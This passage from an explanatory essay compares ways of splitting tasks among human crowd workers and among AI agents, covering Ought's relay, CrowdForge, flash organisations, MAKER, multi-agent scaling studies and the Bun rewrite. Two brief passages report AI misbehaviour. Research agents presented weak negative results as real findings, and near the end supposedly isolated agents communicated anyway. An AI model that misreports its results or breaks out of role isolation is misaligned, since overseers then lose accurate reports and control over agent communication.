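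A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time, and called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also concluded that 90-second turns made people frantic, and thought that limiting the text each person could receive and send, perhaps to 400 characters, might work better.

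Some of the coordination was easy to automate. A scheduling program took over deciding who should work on which question next, which human managers had struggled to do. But Ought also introduced "oracles", participants who had all the background information and no time limit, to answer the questions Ought could learn least from. Oracles save time, but they make a success harder to interpret, because part of the answer comes from someone who can see the whole problem.

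Ought later asked people to check arguments about film reviews one step at a time, without seeing the review or the other steps. The checkers could expose some false conclusions by spotting an implausible step, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid, even in arguments of five steps or fewer. A bounded subtask has to be tested by itself, and these disagreements show that this can be hard even for a small piece of reasoning.

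### Articles written in small pieces

Crowdsourcing researchers had already had more success dividing other kinds of work into small pieces. In 2011 Aniket Kittur and three colleagues built CrowdForge, a system that divides a task among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do very short jobs for a few cents each. To produce an article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline, and others each found a single fact for one of its sections. Other workers turned the facts into paragraphs, which CrowdForge joined together.

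The researchers produced five articles this way, using an average of 36 small jobs per article at a cost of $3.26 per article. For comparison, they paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Other workers rated all the articles on a five-point scale. The group articles averaged 4.01 and the individual ones 3.75, while the Simple English Wikipedia article got 3.95. The group articles were also longer and more consistent in quality. The difference in ratings is small, and low pay may account for some of it, since someone paid $3.05 to research and write an entire article has good reason to hurry.

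A worker who knew only the topic chose each article's sections, which is modest evidence that people can divide a task without understanding the whole in detail. But the sections hardly affected each other, so nobody had to edit the paragraphs to make them fit. A bad outline could still spoil everything after it, as happened with one of the five articles. In a separate test, workers combined several outlines into one, and other workers preferred the combined outlines 61 per cent of the time.

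A second project, turning a scientific paper into a newspaper article, needed much more help from people who understood the aim. The paper was about how social influence affects which songs become popular. With advice from two journalists, the researchers divided the work into 31 tasks, which took 262 contributions and cost about $100. They had to redesign some tasks. For example, workers couldn't read the whole paper and pick out its main point, so the researchers gave them only its abstract and a sample opening based on another paper.

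The best openings impressed a professional journalist, but the worst were poor. None of the openings or descriptions mentioned one of the paper's important findings, that it was very hard to predict which songs would succeed. The paper's author said many real reporters had missed it too. As with de Prony's tables, people who understood the whole task had decided how to divide it, and the workers completed the pieces.

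### When the plan was fixed

A fixed plan can work very well when its designers know the steps. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2014) proposed organising paid experts through a sequence of linked tasks and handoffs. Slides by Retelny describe a test in which 22 experts in six teams did design, user research and web development from rough sketches. Teams given a ready-made sequence took 13 hours of work on average, while teams that managed themselves took almost 24. The slowest team with a sequence took fewer hours than the fastest team without one. If there were three teams of each kind, this would happen by chance one time in 20.

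The same approach did badly on more open-ended goals. *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) reports that teams using it in a pilot for the study kept failing because nobody could divide the goals completely in advance.

*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) attributes such failures to the workflow itself. According to a reader's summary, 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, workers sometimes found a better solution but could not adopt it within the workflow's constraints. Because one person could complete each step alone, the workflow also encouraged people to think about their own step rather than the finished product. If that is right, dividing work into steps that one person can complete alone also makes workers less likely to notice that the plan is wrong.

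Another summary, 1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms*, lists some remedies. Workers could press a panic button to report a badly designed task, and could send faulty work back to an earlier stage. But someone would have to respond to the button, and the list also includes hiring project managers to do that.

1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows* summarises experience with Turkomatic, a system in which crowd workers divided up a complex task as well as carrying it out. Unsupervised workers found the planning difficult. Workers did better on a range of tasks when they knew more, or when the person who had set the task could review and edit their work in progress.

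### When the plan could change

After their pilot failed, Valentine and colleagues gave online workers roles, teams and managers. They recruited three leaders from outside the research team and gave each a budget and six weeks. A medical student wanted an app for ambulance crews to send injury reports to a hospital, a group of game makers wanted a storytelling card game, and an employee of the consulting firm Accenture wanted a website for planning workshops. The leaders hired 93 people, who completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours. The median task took about three hours.

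Anyone could propose new tasks, new roles or even a different hierarchy by editing a copy of the organisation's plan and sending it to the person one level up, who decided whether to adopt the changes.

| Organisation | Changes | From leaders | From team leads | From other workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance app | 335 | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| Card game | 113 | 21.2% | 47.8% | 31.0% |
| Workshop website | 118 | 66.9% | 17.9% | 15.3% |
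| All three | 566 | 22.4% | 68.2% | 9.4% |

(The last row follows from the other three. The paper's text swaps the overall figures for leaders and other workers.)

Many of the changes dealt with problems the original plan had missed. When the medical student tested the ambulance app with users, he learned that it didn't suit the most serious injuries, and the redesign added 15 tasks. The game makers hired 12 poets to write verses for the cards, then realised they wanted a consistent tone and hired another poet to review them all. Each of the 12 could finish their own job alone, but none could have made the verses match without reading the others' work.

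All three leaders were satisfied, and expert reviewers rated the products acceptable, but the study had no comparison group. The leader of the workshop website succeeded partly by settling for a less ambitious version when he was in danger of missing his deadline and budget. Some workers would have preferred more planning at the start and fewer changes later.

### Time, authority and a view of the whole

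Relay players were free to look at the whole problem and change the plan, but ten minutes often gave them too little time to do either. Longer turns would probably have helped. CrowdForge's workers managed with very short jobs because facts about the city's transport didn't depend on facts about its history. Turn length therefore matters most when the parts depend heavily on each other and each worker has a lot to catch up on.

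The size of the pieces probably doesn't explain why the 2017 organisations succeeded where the pilot had failed, since the earlier method also gave experts substantial pieces of work. Valentine and colleagues made three main changes after the pilot. They put a hierarchy in charge of the work, with one leader or group of leaders at the top, they let workers propose changes to the plan, and they let leaders hire people throughout the project instead of all at the start. They introduced these changes together, so their study can't separate the effects. New hiring supplied skills that the original teams lacked, such as the ability to build a mobile app for the card game. The right to change the plan is probably most useful to people who can see the whole project. About nine in ten of the changes came from leaders and team leads, who could see more of the project than most workers. Turkomatic's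 unsupervised workers had the authority to plan but knew little about the whole project, and they planned poorly.

These experiments were tiny compared with the historical projects. The three organisations used 3,261 hours in total, less than two years of full-time work for one person, so a leader could reasonably hope to follow everything. Mistakes were also easy to fix. A team could rewrite a poem or redesign a screen in a few hours, whereas Hanford's builders could hardly have added fuel tubes once the reactor's steelwork was in place. Nobody has run the relay long enough to find out what a regular team could do after a year of practice.

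The workers also kept their general ability, however small their tasks were. When the ambulance app's developers found they couldn't finish without a server to receive the data, they said so, and the medical student hired three people to build one.

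## Experiments that split long tasks among AI systems

An experimenter can make an AI worker forget everything between steps, which is impossible with a human volunteer. In November 2025, researchers led by Cognizant AI Lab used this to complete a task of more than a million steps without a mistake. Their system, MAKER, gives each step to fresh calls to a language model and chooses an answer by vote (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*).

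### A million moves in a row

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number rose. A single wrong move spoils the result, and a model that gets 99 per cent of its moves right will make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average.

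Each MAKER call receives the rules, a procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns a move and the new position, which the program passes to the next step. The program requests answers to each step until one leads every other by a fixed number of votes, *k*. It discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because these faults are often signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

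Let *p* be the chance that a single call is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong calls agree with each other. The chance that the right answer wins every vote over *s* steps is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

Suppose *p* is 99 per cent and there are a million steps. With a required lead of three votes, a wrong answer wins about one step in 970,000. The program should therefore make about one mistake in the whole task, and the chance that it makes none is about 36 per cent. With a lead of four, a wrong answer wins only about one step in 96 million, and the chance of no mistakes rises to about 99 per cent. Requiring the extra vote increases the average number of calls per step only from about 3.1 to 4.1.

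For the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues used a small, inexpensive OpenAI model that made roughly one error in a thousand steps. They accepted an answer only once it led by three votes, and the system got every move right.

Voting works this well only if the pieces are small. A call that had to make 1,000 moves, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, would get them all right about four times in 100,000, so two calls would hardly ever both return the correct answer. By the paper's formula, making 1,000 moves per call would cost about 23,000 times as much as making one move per call with the same required lead.

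MAKER never checks moves against the puzzle's rules, so it relies on agreement between calls to catch errors. If calls give the same wrong answer more often than the right one, collecting more votes makes the wrong result more certain. At step 10,241, some calls mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and proposed the same illegal move. Their votes were split because they disagreed about the resulting position, but the program still needed 18 votes to settle on the right answer. Models that learned from much the same text could easily share a mistaken belief about an alloy or a control system.

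### Who supplied the procedure

The researchers wrote the procedure into every request. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. With an even number of disks, following these two rules solves the puzzle. The model was following a fixed procedure, much like the people who added and subtracted for de Prony, and a short computer program could have done the work of either.

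Meyerson and colleagues wanted to find out whether models could carry out a very long plan reliably, and deliberately set aside the question of how to find one. They also decided what counted as a step. The task was helped by the fact that the positions of the puzzle's 20 disks fit into a short list containing everything the next worker needs. Few engineering projects have such a complete interface. The researchers report that models often suggest the same procedure without being given one, but the puzzle is famous and its solution is widely available.

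They also made a preliminary attempt to automate the splitting of tasks, using multiplication problems. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, with a rule for combining the answers. To multiply 47 by 36, for example, a call might suggest multiplying 47 by 30 and by 6 and adding the results. Other calls voted on the proposals. The program repeated this up to a fixed depth, then solved the smallest problems and combined the answers, again by voting. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers correctly every time and pairs of six-digit numbers correctly about 95 per cent of the time.

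Models can work out how to split a problem in at least one case, multiplication. But schools teach several ways to split a multiplication, and the two halves can be solved independently. Meyerson and colleagues leave open the possibility that some important problems cannot be split this finely, or would take too much computation to split.

### When a team did worse than one agent

MAKER compares one way of dividing a task with not dividing it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, compares a single agent, meaning a language model that uses tools over many steps, with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program puts their answers together. In a centralised team, one agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the problem as equals.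 The fourth kind combines a coordinator with some direct discussion between the other agents.

Each arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget. The first version of the study covered 180 experiments on four sets of tasks (Kahn, 2025, *Google researchers unlock some truths about getting AI agents to actually work*, Fortune), and a later version covers 260 experiments on six sets. The last two columns below show how far the teams' average scores were above or below the single agent's, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

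| Tasks | Single agent's score | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Research on the web | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Computer administration | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

The financial questions suited a team because one agent could read a company's official filings while another read the news and a third studied its operations. A coordinator then combined their findings.

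In Minecraft, a video game in which players make objects from materials they have collected, each step depended on the one before. A single agent made a wall out of a stone called diorite in three actions: it looked up the recipe, arranged the six blocks and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, a second to check which materials were available and a third to make the wall. The check was redundant because every agent could already see the materials. The agents used much of their budget on messages about the job.

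Kim and colleagues also scored each set of tasks for complexity on a scale from 0 to 1. The financial tasks scored 0.41 and the Minecraft tasks 0.42, yet the teams' results on the two sets were at opposite extremes. Coupling between steps therefore seems to explain the results much better than complexity does, as Simon's account of nearly decomposable systems would suggest.

They found that adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent could do about 45 per cent of the tasks. This figure is less certain than the contrast between finance and Minecraft, because the statistical model behind it explains only 37 per cent of the variation in results, and two of the six task sets used just 20 tasks for each arrangement. The AI models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. If the threshold is real, teams should be worth using on fewer tasks as AI models improve.

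Division worked on the Towers of Hanoi even though the puzzle is at least as sequential as the Minecraft tasks. MAKER's calls already had the procedure, and its designers could add as many votes as they needed, whereas the Minecraft teams had to work out a plan while sharing a fixed budget. A long chain of dependent steps can apparently be divided very finely if somebody already knows the procedure and each worker can pass on everything relevant in a short message.

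### Narrower jobs and the errors between them

In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) varied only how finely he divided the work. His agents had to decide how value-added tax (VAT) applied to 40 invented sales, some between countries. Each case required five decisions: the type of goods or service, the country whose rules applied, the tax rate, any exemption, and whether the buyer had to account for the tax instead of the seller. A conventional program applied the same rules to produce the correct answers.

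The number of workers ranged from one, who made all five decisions, to five, who made one each. The two intermediate arrangements did best, each getting 83 per cent of the cases right, compared with 72 per cent for one worker and 77 per cent for five. Each arrangement had 200 runs, so the intermediate ones each got only 12 more right than the five workers. That difference didn't meet the standard Santos had set beforehand, and he treats it as a hint. A single agent outside this scheme scored 6.5 percentage points lower than an intermediate arrangement with the same text budget, a difference that could also be due to chance.

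Workers with wide jobs tended to make their first error when choosing the country. With five workers on narrow jobs, the first error tended to come in the last decision, which depended on all the others. Narrowing the jobs seems to have moved some of the errors from the individual decisions to the point where the workers had to combine them.

Santos then disrupted the work deliberately. All the arrangements still worked when a worker ran out of time or a shared tool stopped working. When he inserted one false record in the correct format, performance fell in all of them, and it fell most in the most finely divided ones. A worker who sees only a neighbour's result presumably has less chance of noticing that it can't be right. This was a pilot study by one researcher with one family of models, so the experiment needs to be repeated on other kinds of work.

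### The role that needed a strong model

Small models did well in MAKER, but each of their jobs was trivial. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested small models on a more varied task, operating an Android phone to do things such as adding an appointment to a calendar. Several of the researchers work for Minitap, which makes the system they tested.

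Minitap's system divides the work of operating a phone among five roles. One model plans the task, one keeps track of progress, one records what is on the screen, one decides what to do next, and one turns the decisions into taps and typing. The benchmark's software checks whether the phone has ended up in the right state. On 90 tasks, each attempted twice, the system succeeded 79 per cent of the time. When one agent performed all the roles, with nearly all the other features kept, the success rate fell to 53 per cent.

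The researchers then replaced the large model with a much smaller one in every role except the deciding one, and the success rate stayed at 79 per cent. With small models in all five roles, it fell to about 10 per cent. This comparison limits the workers' ability as well as their instructions, so it bears directly on the objection that every piece of a human project needed a general agent. Four of the five roles did not need most of a leading model's ability. Nearly all the general ability the system used was in the deciding role, which probably also accounted for most of the expense, since using small models in the other roles cut the cost of a task only from $1.26 to $1.12.

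Operating a phone is sequential too, but Minitap's system leaves the choice of each action to one agent and gives the record-keeping to others, whereas the Minecraft teams split up the chain of actions itself. Minitap's engineers also designed the roles after studying how a single agent failed. The system could use more resources than a single agent, whereas Kim and colleagues kept resources equal. A typical task took it 281 seconds, compared with 137 for a basic agent working alone.

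### Large programs built by many agents

In 2026 Jarred Sumner used many copies of Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes four groups of 16 copies, which rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Each set of changes went through two reviews meant to find faults before it was accepted, but when the copies had finished, none of the new code would compile into a program a computer could run. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

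Sumner had created Bun, and the existing program supplied most of the architecture. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying he didn't expect the experiment to work until he saw how closely the new code matched the old and how many tests it passed. Claude did most of the integration by repairing one section of the program at a time. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output for problems and telling Claude to change the procedure when he found them. The test suite made about a million checks on Bun's behaviour and worked whichever language Bun was written in.

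Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since a release on 17 June. Willison found signs of an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy, which supports the claim. Anthropic is not a neutral party, because Claude did the work and the company uses the result. Anthropic's event page also credits Sumner and "his team", so the job may have involved more people than the single engineer in the story.

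A second project started from manuals instead of code. For *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude write new versions of ten Linux utilities, small programs for jobs such as searching files. A main agent turned each manual into a list of features and a set of tests. It then drafted the architecture, which another agent criticised until it had no more objections. Where the manual was ambiguous or left something out, the main agent suggested an answer and a person decided.

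The main agent waited until then to assign the features to new agents, each of which saw little beyond its own task. The main agent combined their work, and the program had to pass all the tests. The researchers then ran the new programs and the standard human-written ones on large amounts of random input. The new programs were typically at least as reliable. They had fewer memory errors but were more likely to get stuck in an endless loop.

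This is close to the scheme in Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, and it confirms that the scheme still needs a person or system with a broad view. The main agent used the researchers' strongest available model and could process about a million tokens, or several hundred thousand words, at once. Shafique and colleagues add that the quality of the programs depended heavily on the instructions and on how the person in charge responded to problems.

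In both projects, people could say in great detail what the finished product should do before the agents started. Bun's million checks were like the clicks in Simon's faulty safe, because an agent could tell when it had broken something without understanding the rest of the program. The bomb's designers in 1942 had no such tests. People building a new kind of machine have to write the tests as they work, and often have to change them when an assumption fails.

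### Open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed this advantage. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI research papers and gave each to an agent, which had six days, $3,000 for calls to Claude Opus 4.8, and further money for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents had written as if it were a submission to a leading conference.

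The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed lines of research much like those the authors had followed. But they tested these ideas on small datasets, many of them invented or chosen by hand, and presented weak negative results as real findings. The authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

As with Segrè's plutonium measurement, finding the problem with the agents' work was easier than deciding what to do about it. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that, although they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

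Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to try newer models, which may do better.

The experiment suggests that in mid-2026 AI systems were much better at the engineering in a research project than at deciding what to investigate and when to start again. A project that used them would have needed people for those decisions, whether or not it divided up the rest of the work. The results don't favour bounded services over a unified planner, because each agent was in charge of its whole project and the experiment didn't test bounded services.

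### What a famous proof can test

The Riemann Hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude proved, is in the same class of problem as Fermat's Last Theorem, which is on Barnett and Gillen's list of hard tasks. The proof might therefore seem to test Barnett and Gillen's prediction that an AI able to do such work will choose its actions for their outcomes.

Part of the work on such a proof can be almost perfectly bounded. Suppose a mathematician plans to prove a theorem using 30 lemmas, smaller results that together imply it. A different system could attempt each lemma, and a proof-checking program could verify the answer. But a lemma can turn out to be false, or true but useless, and then somebody has to find another route. Barnett and Gillen's prediction is about whoever chooses the lemmas and replaces the ones that fail.

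A correct proof doesn't show whether Alpöge or Claude chose which routes to try. To test the prediction, researchers would need a record of the routes they tried and abandoned, and of who suggested each new one. If Claude chose the routes, the proof would support Barnett and Gillen. If Alpöge chose them, it would be an example of a person planning while an AI does bounded work. Even if Claude chose the routes, its goal could have ended with the proof, as Drexler recommends.

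### General models in limited roles

Almost all the AI workers in these experiments were general language models given small jobs through instructions or software. The model that moved disks for MAKER, for example, could also have written a letter. The experiments therefore mostly test Drexler's later position, in which capable systems fill limited roles, and provide less evidence about what systems with only narrow abilities could do.

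Meyerson and colleagues expect small roles to make AI safer, because a model that sees only one step has little chance to do harm or collude with other models. MAKER's calls had no tools and passed on only a move and a position. The copies of Claude that translated Bun had to change files and share the results, so keeping them to their roles depended more on their instructions. In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated anyway, so developers can't assume that the limits of a role will hold.
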